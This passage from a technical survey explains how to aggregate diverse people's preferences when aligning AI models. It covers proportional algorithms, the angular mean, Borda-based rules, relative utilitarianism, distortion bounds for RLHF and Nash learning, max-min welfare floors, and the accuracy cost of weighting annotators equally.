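In both populations, two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer X to Z, and two thirds prefer Y to Z, so the comparison data are identical. Yet random dictatorship would choose Y a third of the time in the first population and never in the second. Records of who made each comparison would distinguish the two populations, since only the first contains people who prefer Y to X and X to Z.

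Exact proportionality therefore can't be achieved with anonymous comparisons, so Kim and colleagues ask for two weaker properties. Population-proportional alignment requires the ratio of each option's probability to the share of people who rank it first to be at least some positive level. A level of 1 would be exact proportionality. Population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can gain by misreporting. If a fraction w of the people share a favourite, its probability must be at most a × w + (1 − a) however they misreport, where a is a fixed positive number. Only a group that makes up the whole population could then make its favourite certain to win.

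Standard training violates both properties if developers optimise fully for reward. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, the trained model always gives A, so B's supporters get no share of the decisions. The same happens with Nash learning from human feedback, a method for finding a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. Most developers keep a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes the result less extreme, as in the ten-person example.

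Kim and colleagues illustrate manipulation with an election in which 30% of voters rank the options X, Y, Z, 45% rank them Y, X, Z, and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. X has the highest Borda count and wins. If the 45% falsely rank X last, Y wins with certainty. Under Nash learning, a group of one third can also raise the probability of its favourite option close to 100% in some nearly tied populations.

Their own algorithm has three steps:

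1. For each option, find the rival that the most people prefer to it.
2. Take the share of people who do not prefer that rival. Call it u. Everybody who ranks the option first belongs to this share, so the option's group can't be larger than u.
3. Give each option a probability proportional to its u.

In the two populations with identical comparisons, u is 2/3 for X and 1/3 each for Y and Z. Dividing each value by their sum, 4/3, gives X a probability of 50% and Y and Z 25% each. Whichever population is real, every group gets at least three quarters of its share. In general, each group gets at least its share divided by the sum of the u values, which developers can calculate from their data.

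The algorithm also does well in the election that the 45% group could manipulate. When everyone reports honestly, it gives X, Y and Z probabilities of 44%, 36% and 20%. If the group falsely ranks X last, the probabilities become 30%, 45% and 25%, so lying raises Y's probability only to its supporters' true share. The general guarantee is looser. A group with a share of w can raise its favourite's probability to at most (1 + w)/2, which is 65% for a group of 30%.

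No algorithm based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group its full share. Suppose there are M options and the population splits evenly on every pair. The data then give no reason to favour any option, but half of the people might rank one option first while the other half rank it last. An algorithm that gives every option a probability of 1/M gives that option's supporters, who are half the population, only 2/M of their share, or a tenth when there are 20 options. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on such comparisons can guarantee more.

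Proportional alignment also rules out always choosing an option that beats every rival in a majority vote, because the minority's favourite must keep some probability. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually moves the algorithm from proportionality towards always choosing such an option. The next table shows their results with the setting at zero. The win rate is how often people prefer the method's output to a randomly chosen film or, in the last three tasks, to the original language model's answer.

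| Task | Method | Win rate | Smallest fraction of its share that any group gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 films | Standard training | 78% | 0% |
| 20 films | Nash learning | 77% | 0% |
| 20 films | Proportional algorithm | 60% | 49% |
| Favourite colours | Direct preference optimisation | 86% | 0% |
| Favourite colours | Proportional algorithm | 62% | 9% |
| Answers by level of expertise | Direct preference optimisation | 77% | 13% |
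| Answers by level of expertise | Proportional algorithm | 76% | 14% |
| Answers by friendliness | Direct preference optimisation | 85% | 38% |
| Answers by friendliness | Proportional algorithm | 84% | 50% |

The clearest result comes from the film test, which used 1,297 people's rankings. The proportional algorithm gave every group at least about half of its share, but lowered the win rate by 18 points. When a single group misreported its preferences, its favourite's probability rose by an average of 6.1 points under standard training and 1.2 points under Nash learning. Under the proportional algorithm with a moderate setting, it rose by less than 0.1 points.

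The language-model results are weaker. The participants were simulated, and in the colour task the worst-served group got only 9% of its share. In the last two tasks, a language model also judged which group each answer suited. This measure is noisy, so the small differences are hard to interpret. A developer with a short list of options could avoid much of the difficulty by asking each participant to name a favourite.

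A related approach, which Halpern, Micha and co-authors introduced in 2025 as pairwise calibrated rewards, trains several reward models instead of one. For every pair of answers, the fraction of reward models that favour the first answer should match the fraction of participants who prefer it. A developer could then train one language model on each reward model and use them in proportion, so that their outputs still reflect the participants' disagreement. But Kim and colleagues point out that recovering such a set of models from anonymous comparisons is an ill-conditioned problem, meaning that the data leave the answer underdetermined. For example, three equally weighted reward models can match the first population above, and two models with weights of two thirds and one third can match the second. Both sets are perfectly calibrated to the same data, but only one includes a model that favours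 Y over both rivals.

### The angular mean

When developers know each participant's scoring vector, they can do better without using chance. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) looks for a single fixed scoring vector that treats every type of participant proportionally over time. A fixed vector has practical advantages because everybody can inspect the weights and the system ranks the same two items the same way every time.

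The proposed solution is the angular mean, which minimises the sum of squared angles between the result and each participant's vector. The direction of the arithmetic mean instead minimises the sum of squared straight-line distances. The two measures are nearly the same for small angles but diverge for large ones. On the unit circle, moving a participant's vector from 170° to 180° away from the result hardly changes the straight-line distance, although the angle grows by ten degrees. Under the arithmetic mean, a participant who is almost completely opposed to the result therefore has little influence on it.

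For two groups, the angular mean's angle from each group's vector is inversely proportional to that group's size. If groups of 70% and 30% have vectors 170° apart, the angular mean lies 0.3 × 170° = 51° from the majority's vector and 119° from the minority's. The arithmetic mean lies only 7° from the majority's.

| Rule | Pairs ranked as the majority would | Pairs ranked as the minority would | Disputed pairs the minority wins |
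|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 96% | 10% | 4% |
| Angular mean | 72% | 34% | 30% |
| Random dictatorship, with a new draw for each pair | 72% | 34% | 30% |

With two groups, the angular mean thus matches random dictatorship's shares exactly, with no element of chance.

With more groups, Baharav and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often the combined ranking agrees with each group. They call a rule individually proportional if, for each type of participant, it ranks at least a fraction p of all pairs as that type would, on average over many items, where p is the type's share of the population. By the formula that links angles to agreement, this holds if the result is at most (1 − p) × 180° from each type's vector. They prove that the angular mean is always within this angle, in any number of dimensions. Mathematicians had previously known this only for vectors in a plane.

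The proof pictures every vector as a point on a sphere and assumes that some type breaks the limit.

1. Let D be the angle between the angular mean and the type's vector, and suppose that D is greater than (1 − p) × 180°.
2. Start at the angular mean and move directly away from the type's point, along a circle around the whole sphere, for p × 360°. The path passes the point opposite the type's and comes round the other side, where it ends up closer to the type than it began.
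3. The move may take the result further from the other types. But a triangle's third side is shorter on a sphere than on flat paper if the other two sides and the angle between them stay the same, so ordinary trigonometry gives an upper limit on the new distances.
4. At a minimum, the pulls of all the types balance, so the terms that depend on the other types' directions can be replaced by the pull of the type in question. The sum of squared angles then changes by at most 720p × ((1 − p) × 180 − D), with D in degrees.
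5. This is negative because D is greater than (1 − p) × 180°. The new point therefore has a smaller sum than the angular mean, which is impossible.

The arithmetic mean does not guarantee each group its share of the decisions. If a majority and a minority have exactly opposite vectors, the mean returns the majority's vector, and the minority agrees with none of the resulting rankings.

The theorem assumes the same symmetry as Feffer and colleagues' analysis. The chance of drawing an item may depend on how far its features are from the centre but not on their direction. Percentile scores on independent features fill a square or a cube, which doesn't look the same after every rotation, so they don't quite meet this condition, although Baharav and colleagues suggest they would. Correlated features, such as income and education, depart further from symmetry. In the researchers' experiments, the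 angular mean stayed proportional with asymmetric items too, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The angular mean has no general formula, and a search that improves the result in small steps can stop at a point that isn't the best. Starting from the arithmetic mean usually avoids this. A small error is tolerable, since using a vector 1.8° from the true angular mean reduces anyone's agreement by at most one percentage point.

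### Proportionality within each batch

A group that gets its share on average over many rankings may still be dissatisfied if it gets nothing in the current one. Baharav and colleagues therefore consider batches, sets of items that the system ranks together, such as ten charities that could receive today's food donation. A batch of ten has 45 pairs, so a group with 30% of the people deserves to get its way on 13.5 of them.

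No fixed scoring vector can ensure that every group gets its share of the decisions. Suppose the items in a batch differ only in how much they have of one fixed bundle of features, so they all lie on a line. Any scoring vector then ranks them in one order, in the exact reverse order, or all equally. If two groups want opposite orders, a vector that doesn't rank the items equally agrees with one group on every pair and with the other on none. Random items rarely lie exactly on a line, but batches that come close are enough for the general proof. The proof covers all batches of at least three items and holds even when every group deserves a whole number of pairs.

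Baharav and colleagues measure the shortfall of the worst-served type in each batch and average it over batches. The gap between this measure and long-run proportionality shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, and it is larger when the smallest type has a very small share.

A rule that recalculates its priorities for each batch can avoid the problem. In *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2025) observes that when two opposite rankings have weights of 51% and 49%, most classic methods return the first. His Proportional Sequential Borda rule builds a ranking from the top down. It places the option with the highest weighted Borda count first, removes it, and reduces each participant's weight in proportion to their contribution to that option's score. It then repeats this with the remaining options, so people who contributed more to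 the last choice have less influence over the next one.

For example, suppose 70% of participants rank four items A, B, C, D and 30% rank them D, C, B, A. The items form six pairs, so the two groups start with weights of 4.2 and 1.8. Filling each place in the ranking uses up one point for every pair it settles.

1. A has the highest score and takes first place, which settles three pairs. All of A's score came from the majority, whose weight falls to 1.2.
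2. The minority now has more weight, and D takes second place. This settles two pairs and uses up the minority's weight.
3. The majority decides the last pair and puts B above C.

The resulting ranking is A, D, B, C, which agrees with the majority on four pairs and with the minority on two. Without these adjustments, the Borda count would return A, B, C, D, which agrees with the minority on no pairs.

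Lederer proves that the output of the Proportional Sequential Borda rule agrees with every input ranking of weight p on at least p times the number of candidate pairs, rounded down. In an example with seven candidates, this means the output must agree with a ranking of 10% weight on at least two of the 21 pairs, and it agrees on four. The Kemeny rule, which maximises total agreement with the input rankings, returns the exact reverse of that ranking and so agrees with it on none.

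This guarantee covers people who submit identical rankings, but not groups whose rankings differ. Lederer's Flow-adjusting Borda rule updates the weights in a more elaborate way and extends the guarantee to any group, although different members may benefit from different pairs. Both rules guarantee that a group with total weight p agrees, on average, with the combined ranking on at least about p/4 of the pairs. For a group with 30% of the weight and ten items to rank, this is only about three of the 45 pairs.

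Recalculating also makes the rules harder to explain. Whether D ranks above B can depend on which other items are in the batch. The system also needs everyone's ranking each time.

### Tests on real scoring vectors

Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on scoring vectors learned from real people: 137 voters from the Moral Machine, 404 from a kidney-allocation study and 19 from 412 Food Rescue. In the original data, all five rules were easily proportional and performed almost identically, so the choice of rule hardly matters for populations like these. People's vectors were fairly similar, with an average angle between two voters of 21° in the Moral Machine data and about 60° in the other two datasets. The angular and arithmetic means were never more than 1.2° apart.

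To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features in each data set that made the angles between voters vary most. The table gives the worst-served voter's agreement as a multiple of what that voter deserves, so a value below 1 violates individual proportionality.

| Data, two features only | Arithmetic mean | Angular mean | Geometric median | Borda | Proportional Sequential Borda |
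|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food rescue | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Kidney allocation | 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 11 | 76 |
| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

The angular mean is proportional in all three cases and the arithmetic mean in only one. But Borda beats the angular mean in two of the three, and Proportional Sequential Borda is far ahead of every other rule, so requiring a fixed scoring vector noticeably worsens the results. A harsher test used small samples of voters selected for their sharply opposed views. The angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda remained proportional, while the other three rules stayed near the minimum and often fell below it.

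These are multiples of a small share, because each voter counts as a separate type and one of 404 voters deserves to agree with only about 0.25% of the pairs. At the angular mean's multiple of 3.3 for the kidney data, the worst-served voter agrees with only 0.8% of the pairs, compared with 0.07% under the arithmetic mean and 19% under Proportional Sequential Borda. If 120 voters had exactly the same vector, they would form one type and deserve 30%. If they agreed only loosely, the theorem would guarantee each of them only 0.25%. Individual proportionality therefore guarantees strong protection to a minority only when its members are united.

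### Objections to dividing the decisions

A compromise may suit everybody better than taking turns. Suppose 70% of people give option A a score of 10, option C 8 and option B 0, while the other 30% give B 10, C 8 and A 0. Random dictatorship chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, so the majority gets 7 on average and the minority gets 3. Always choosing C would give both groups 8. Kim and colleagues' algorithm chooses C only 23% of the time because its version of proportionality is defined using only first choices, a limitation they acknowledge. Under their algorithm, the majority gets about 7.2 on average and the minority about 4.2.

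The angular mean is less vulnerable to this objection, since it can favour items that are acceptable to both groups. But if people's scores are comparable, the majority still loses more in total than the minority gains when the angular mean replaces the arithmetic mean. With symmetric items, a group's average gain from the system's choice between two items is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the group's vector and the system's. In the 170° example, the population's average gain is 0.41 under the arithmetic mean, 0.30 under the angular mean and 0.17 under random dictatorship, on a scale where 1 means that everybody always gets their way. The angular mean does better than random dictatorship because it tends to side with the minority on pairs that matter less to the majority. Somebody who defends replacing the arithmetic mean with the angular mean has to value fair shares for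 their own sake, or doubt that the scores are comparable.

Counting decisions also treats them all as equally important. A minority could win 30% of the pairs and still lose all the ones it cares about most. Weighting decisions by importance would address this, but somebody would have to set the weights, and participants would have a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

Some decisions shouldn't be divided among groups. If 30% of annotators believe a false date for a treaty, a language model shouldn't give that date 30% of the time. A self-driving car also shouldn't treat two identical emergencies differently because it is another group's turn. A fixed scoring vector avoids that inconsistency, but it can't make a single serious decision proportional, since one side must lose. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* acknowledges that the majority's choice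 may be best for a one-off decision. The case for proportionality is strongest when a system makes many decisions of similar importance on matters of taste or value, as a recommendation service does.

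## Counting every person's welfare equally

A group can get its fair share of decisions and still lose the ones it cares about most. Under the utilitarian reading of equality, the system should instead add up everyone's gains and losses, weighting each unit equally, and choose the option with the largest total. In the ten-person example, suppose each of A's six supporters would gain 1 from getting A instead of B, and each of B's four supporters would gain 2 from getting B instead of A. The total gain is 6 for A and 8 for B, so B should win despite having fewer supporters.

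This calculation requires a number for how much each person cares, in units that mean the same for everybody.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding up utilities. It concerns choices between lotteries, such as a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which means that each option can be assigned a number so that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value. He assumed the same of an observer who ranks lotteries on society's behalf. Under a version of Pareto efficiency, the observer must also prefer any change that benefits somebody and harms nobody, and must be indifferent whenever everybody is indifferent.

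Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a modern statement of the result. The observer must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, and every weight is positive. The reasoning is short:

1. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everybody is indifferent between them, so the observer is too. The observer's value for a lottery therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities.
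2. Mix two lotteries half and half. Each person's expected utility is then the average of the two original values, and so is the observer's. Other mixtures work in the same way.
3. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, turns every mixture of lists into the matching mixture of values.
4. If one person gains and everyone else is indifferent, the observer must approve, so that person's weight is positive.

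The last step assumes that for each person there are two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not. This assumption also makes the weights unique once everyone's utility numbers are fixed.

However, the theorem can't make the weights equal, because the units of each person's utility are arbitrary. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten and divide their weight by ten, the observer ranks every lottery as before. Weights of 1 and 1 become 0.1 and 1 without any change in how the observer treats the two people. The scoring vectors (2, 1) and (20, 10) in the self-driving car example posed the same problem.

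The economist Amartya Sen, and later Weymark, raised a deeper objection. People's preferences over lotteries only rank the lotteries. Expected utilities are a convenient way to record that ranking, but other sets of numbers record it equally well. If somebody's well-being were the square of their expected utility, the observer who added up expected utilities would not be adding up well-being.

### Putting everybody on the same scale

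Relative utilitarianism sets the units by convention. It gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best option a utility of 1, then adds up everyone's utilities for each option. Each person's preferences between lotteries determine the values in between. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of their best option and a 10% chance of their worst, B has a utility of 0.9 for them.

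The next table has three participants who start with numbers on their own scales.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant one, own scale | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Participant two, own scale | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Participant three, own scale | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Participant one, rescaled | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Participant two, rescaled | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Participant three, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total after rescaling | 2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

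A beats B and C by two votes to one. A also has the highest total on the original scales, 60 to B's 51, but only because participant two uses large numbers. B wins under relative utilitarianism, since it is only slightly worse than A for the first two participants and is the third's favourite.

B's victory depends on C, although nobody ranks C first. Without C, each participant would give 1 to one of the remaining options and 0 to the other, and A would win by 2 to 1. With only two options, relative utilitarianism is the same as majority rule. Adding options can also reduce a person's influence. Suppose a fourth option is worth −98 to participant three and 0 to the others on their own scales. Participant three's rescaled values for A and B become 0.98 and 1, and A wins with 2.98 against 2.7. Because participant three dislikes the fourth option so strongly, their preference for B over A now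 counts for only 0.02.

Dhillon and Mertens accept this kind of dependence in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). They start from the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy together. One condition is that society's choice between two options must not depend on how people feel about other options. They weaken the conditions, mainly by letting society consider how strongly people feel, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions. This is a strong argument for the rule in their setting, but a language model's possible answers have no natural list, so whoever decides which terrible answers to include affects how much each person's everyday preferences count.

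Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding one condition to Harsanyi's. If two people disagree about a pair of lotteries, their preferences are equally strong on the 0–1 scale, and everyone else is indifferent, then the observer must be indifferent too. The two opposing preferences cancel only if both people have equal weight. Karni and Weymark present the 0–1 scale as a moral judgement. It treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. The rule therefore resembles a ballot on which each person can score their best option at most one point above their worst.

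### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argued instead that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. On this view, giving each person one vote is right when everyone has about the same amount at stake. The principle also explains why residents of one town don't vote on another town's swimming pool.

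With two options, voting by stakes gives the utilitarian result. If B's supporters in the ten-person example have two votes each because they have twice as much to gain, B wins by 8 to 6. If relative utilitarianism rescaled each question separately, everybody's stake would be 1, and B's supporters would not get the extra votes. To capture differences in stakes, developers would have to set each person's scale once, across many questions.

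Defenders of equal votes can reply that somebody has to measure the stakes and would then hold much of the power. People also disagree about what their interests are. In a dispute over how a language model should discuss abortion, both sides may believe that lives or basic freedoms depend on the answer, and any official estimate of their stakes would partly settle the dispute in advance. An equal vote avoids that judgement and publicly recognises everyone's equal standing. Differences in stakes may also partly even out if the same people face many decisions together.

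The reply is strong when people disagree about values, but weaker when the stakes are visible and hardly anyone disputes them. In food donation, for example, a recipient organisation plainly has more to lose from a bad allocation rule than a donor does.

### What comparisons leave out

Developers of language models usually have only comparisons, without utilities or estimates of stakes. Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons can't reveal which answer has the highest average score. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much this limitation can reduce welfare.

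Distortion measures how much welfare a method can lose. For each population, the highest average utility that any policy could achieve is divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 4 means that people might get only a quarter of it.

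In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers an option worth u to one worth v with probability σ(k × (u − v)). The number k describes how reliably people choose what is better for them. Even with unlimited data, if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)).

An example with k = 5 shows why. Suppose 2.5% of people value one special option at 1 and every other option at 0. The remaining 97.5% value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.01. The small group almost always chooses the special option, while the large group is nearly indifferent and rejects it only slightly more than half the time. Overall, every option, including the special one, wins about 50% of its comparisons. The data therefore don't reveal which option is special, even though its average utility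 is about two and a half times that of any other.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. The proof takes four steps:

1. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility.
2. The chance that a person prefers an option worth u to one worth v exceeds one half by at most k × (u/4 − m × v), where m = (σ(k) − 1/2) / k. This is because σ rises most steeply at zero, with a slope of 1/4, and its average slope between 0 and k is only m.
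3. Average this inequality over people and over the two policies' answers. By step 1, the left side is at least zero, so a quarter of the Nash policy's average utility is at least m times the best policy's.
4. The best average utility is therefore at most 1/(4m) times the Nash policy's, which is the formula above.

In the idealised case, pooled training ranks options by Borda count. The equivalent proof for pooled training uses step 2 twice, so the upper limit is the square of the formula.

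| k | Chance of choosing the better option when the gap is 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for pooled training without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The exact distortion of pooled training is unknown, but for large k it is at least about k, which is twice the distortion of Nash learning. Both methods get worse as people more reliably pick the option they prefer, because occasional inconsistency shows how close two options are for a person. If someone always picks the better option, their choices don't show whether it is much better or barely better.

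### When the model must stay close to its starting point

When developers limit how far the trained model may move from the starting model, the distortion of pooled training can grow exponentially with k. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best policy within that limit.

A version of Gölz and colleagues' example with k = 5 uses three answers. The last column gives the share of comparisons each answer wins against C.

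| Answer | Utility for 97% of people | Utility for 3% of people | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

About 71% of direct comparisons between A and B favour A. But if C appears in the data several hundred times as often as either of them, the fit depends almost entirely on how A and B do against C, and it scores B above A. That ranking would be harmless if the model could answer C. If the starting model almost never produces C, though, and the limit keeps it rare, training moves the model to B, which gives people about a sixth of the average utility that A would have given them.

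This example depends on the compared answers differing greatly from the starting model's usual answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad pooled training can be when the two match, so developers who collect comparisons on their own model's typical answers may avoid the worst of the problem. If the method for choosing pairs also pairs some answers with particular others unusually often, no function of k limits the distortion.

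With two or more linked comparisons per person, a method might in principle do better than the bound. It would have to give substantial probability to an option that loses to every rival by majority vote, because a few people could care intensely about that option. Many voting rules, including Borda, exclude such options by design.

### Different answers for different groups

Average welfare can be high even when a system serves one group badly. A system that knows something about its users can give different groups different answers. This is easy if the groups don't overlap but harder if they do, because a user who is young, a parent and an expert belongs to three groups but receives only one answer.

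*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) handles overlapping groups by keeping one candidate policy for each group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the policies for all the groups they belong to. After each comparison, the algorithm shifts every relevant policy towards answers that did well and increases the weight of policies that would have beaten the mixture. As a result, no single fixed policy beats the resulting policy by much within any group, so the four-step argument gives each group the same distortion bound that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer and the limit allows the model to give it every time, that group's distortion approaches 1.

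Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and on a language model's ratings of six answers to a science question, which it gave while playing different personas. They used both sets of ratings to simulate comparisons and measure welfare. The table gives the average distortion of the worst-served group.

| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
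| Same method, treating everybody as one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, both methods that trained one policy for everybody left the worst-served group further behind than no training did. They raised the population's average welfare but lowered that of several groups. These distortions are far below the theoretical bound, which is infinite here because the simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher.

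The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a separate sample of the ratings, so the gains may be smaller for groups chosen without that knowledge. The approach also works only where people can receive different outcomes, so it can't help a food charity that has one donation to give to one recipient.

### Extra weight for people who lose most

When everyone must share one outcome, the highest total welfare may still come from sacrificing a few people. Some designers therefore think the people who would lose most should count for more. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind, MaxMin-RLHF. It sorts annotators into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to raise the expected reward of the worst-off group.

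A max-min rule protects small groups, because a group's size doesn't affect the priority it gets, but it can greatly reduce average welfare. If one option gives 99 people a welfare of 9 and one person a welfare of 1, and another gives everybody 2, the rule chooses the second, although the average falls from 8.92 to 2.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a more adjustable version. They measure a person's welfare relative to a model that tosses a coin between the two options on every query, so a negative value means that the person would prefer the coin. The designer sets a floor for each person's welfare and then looks for the highest average that respects all the floors. They prove that the solution also maximises an ordinary weighted sum of welfare, in which person n's weight is

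w(n) + η(n).

Here w(n) is the person's original weight, and η(n) is an addition that can be positive only if their welfare is at their floor. The addition is also the rate at which the highest possible total falls as the floor protecting that person rises.

In the ten-person example, suppose everybody has an original weight of 1 and gains 1 from getting the answer they prefer. If the model gives A with probability p, each A supporter's welfare is p − 0.5 and each B supporter's is 0.5 − p.

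| Floor | Probability of A | Welfare of each A supporter | Welfare of each B supporter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| −0.3 | 80% | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a floor of −0.1, each of B's supporters gets an extra weight of 0.5. Their combined weight is then 4 × 1.5 = 6, the same as that of A's supporters, so the weighted sum is the same for both answers and the floor determines the mixture. Raising the floor by 0.1 lowers total welfare by 0.2. The loss is this large because there is only one question, on which one side's gain is the other side's loss. With many questions, the model could protect B's supporters with a smaller loss in total welfare by giving the answers they prefer on the questions that matter most to them.

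A floor of zero ensures that nobody does worse than under the coin toss. The designer could instead limit each person's loss to some fraction of the most they could gain. The highest common floor that a model can meet gives the max-min solution, so max-min is one end of the range of possible floors. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider people with some public spirit, who accept a loss if the average gain is large enough. Such a person, if they weigh their own welfare and the average equally, accepts a loss up to the size of the average gain.

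### The price of protection

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the floors on the 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment data. Even the model with the highest average welfare left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would. With floors, nobody's loss exceeded the chosen limit, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Their theory implies that each equal increase in the floor lowers average welfare by at least as much as the one before. Most of the drop in average welfare came from a few people whose preferences conflicted sharply with everyone else's. If one of them left the data set, nearly everyone else would benefit.

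Random dictatorship instead protects people through a lottery in which everyone has an equal chance of deciding the outcome. The next table shows how much average welfare this loses, as a share of the highest possible average. The majority's lead is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question.

| Data | Average welfare lost under the lottery | Average majority lead |
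|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food rescue | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 41 points |

The lottery loses more welfare where people are more evenly divided. In theory, it could lose almost all the available welfare if a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite, because the lottery doesn't account for how strongly people feel.

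All these welfare figures depend on comparing scoring vectors fitted to different people's choices. Somebody who chooses consistently gets a longer vector than somebody with the same tastes who answers carelessly, so the careless person counts as having less at stake. The fitting method also shrinks vectors towards zero, which tends to affect people with few comparisons most. Utilitarian weighting can therefore bring back some of the advantage of prolific annotators that weighting by person was meant to remove. Designers could rescale the vectors first, but that involves the same kind of moral choice as relative utilitarianism.

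### Measuring who is served worst

Another way to find neglected people is to measure how badly a model predicts each person's preferences. In *From Efficiency to Equity*, Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024) calculate an error for each user and apply measures that economists use for incomes. These include the error of the worst-served user, the gap between the highest and lowest errors, and the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all errors are equal. The paper also compares the total error of the worst-served fifth of users with that of the best-served fifth.

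Their clearest test used 1,000 people, selected for their very different tastes, who had each rated the same 100 jokes. As training continued, the average error fell, but the highest error and the Gini coefficient rose. Since everybody had rated every joke, unequal amounts of data can't explain the growing gap. The next table compares two ways of rescaling people's ratings before training: separately for each person, or jointly with Mehestan.

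| Measure | Separate rescaling from lowest to highest | Mehestan |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| Gap between highest and lowest error | 0.78 | 2.19 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Error of the worst-served fifth divided by that of the best-served fifth | 4.8 | 2.8 |

Gowaikar and colleagues interpret the Mehestan results as showing greater equality but lower accuracy. The relative measures support this, but the average error more than tripled, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served users nearly tripled. Some of this increase may come from Mehestan stretching people's ratings, since the same mistake produces a larger squared error on a stretched scale. If the increase is real, the worst-served user is worse off under Mehestan, even though it looks more equal on the relative measures, and a max-min rule would rule it out.

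## What equal weight costs in accuracy

Giving everybody equal weight leaves some data almost unused. In the ten-person example, the tenth person's 91 judgements together count only as much as each other person's single judgement. Whether that hurts accuracy depends on what the developers want to find out. They may want the average opinion of a group, where every member's view is part of the answer. Or they may want a fact, such as the date of a treaty, which some people know better than others.

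### Estimating an average opinion

Suppose several people rate the same answer, and person i rates it m(i) times. Each rating is the person's true view plus random noise with variance s². The true views vary from person to person with variance t². The developers want the average of these people's true views. They estimate it with a weighted average, in which person i's mean rating has weight w(i) and the weights add up to one. With n people, the expected squared error is

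s² × sum of w(i)² / m(i) + t² × sum of (w(i) − 1/n)².

The first term comes from noise, and it falls when people with many ratings get more weight. The second term comes from giving people more or less than an equal share, and it is zero under equal weights. With the contribution counts from the ten-person example and s² = 1, the errors are:

- Equal weight per person: the noise term is (9 + 1/91) / 100, so the error is 0.090 for any t².
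- Equal weight per rating: the noise term is only 0.010. But nine people get 0.09 less than an equal share and the tenth gets 0.81 more, and 9 × 0.09² + 0.81² = 0.729, so the error is 0.010 + 0.729t².

If everybody holds the same view, equal weight per person makes the error nine times as large. Equal weight becomes the better choice once t² exceeds about 0.11, where the standard deviation of people's true views is a third of that of the noise in a single rating. Fairly mild disagreement is therefore enough to justify equal weights.

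This calculation also favors pooling, because it assumes that how active people are is unrelated to their opinions. If more active people think differently from the rest, pooling also biases the result, and recruiting more people in the same proportions doesn't reduce the bias.

If each of the ten people instead gave ten ratings, both methods would have an error of 0.010, whatever the value of t².

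### Shrinkage

The weights that minimise the error lie between the two extremes. They are proportional to

1 / (t² + s² / m(i)).

When t² is zero, this gives every rating the same weight. As t² grows, it approaches equal weight per person.

| t² | Error, equal weight per person | Error, equal weight per rating | Error, best weights | Tenth person's share of the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
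| 0 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 91% |
| 0.11 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.050 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.739 | 0.082 | 18% |

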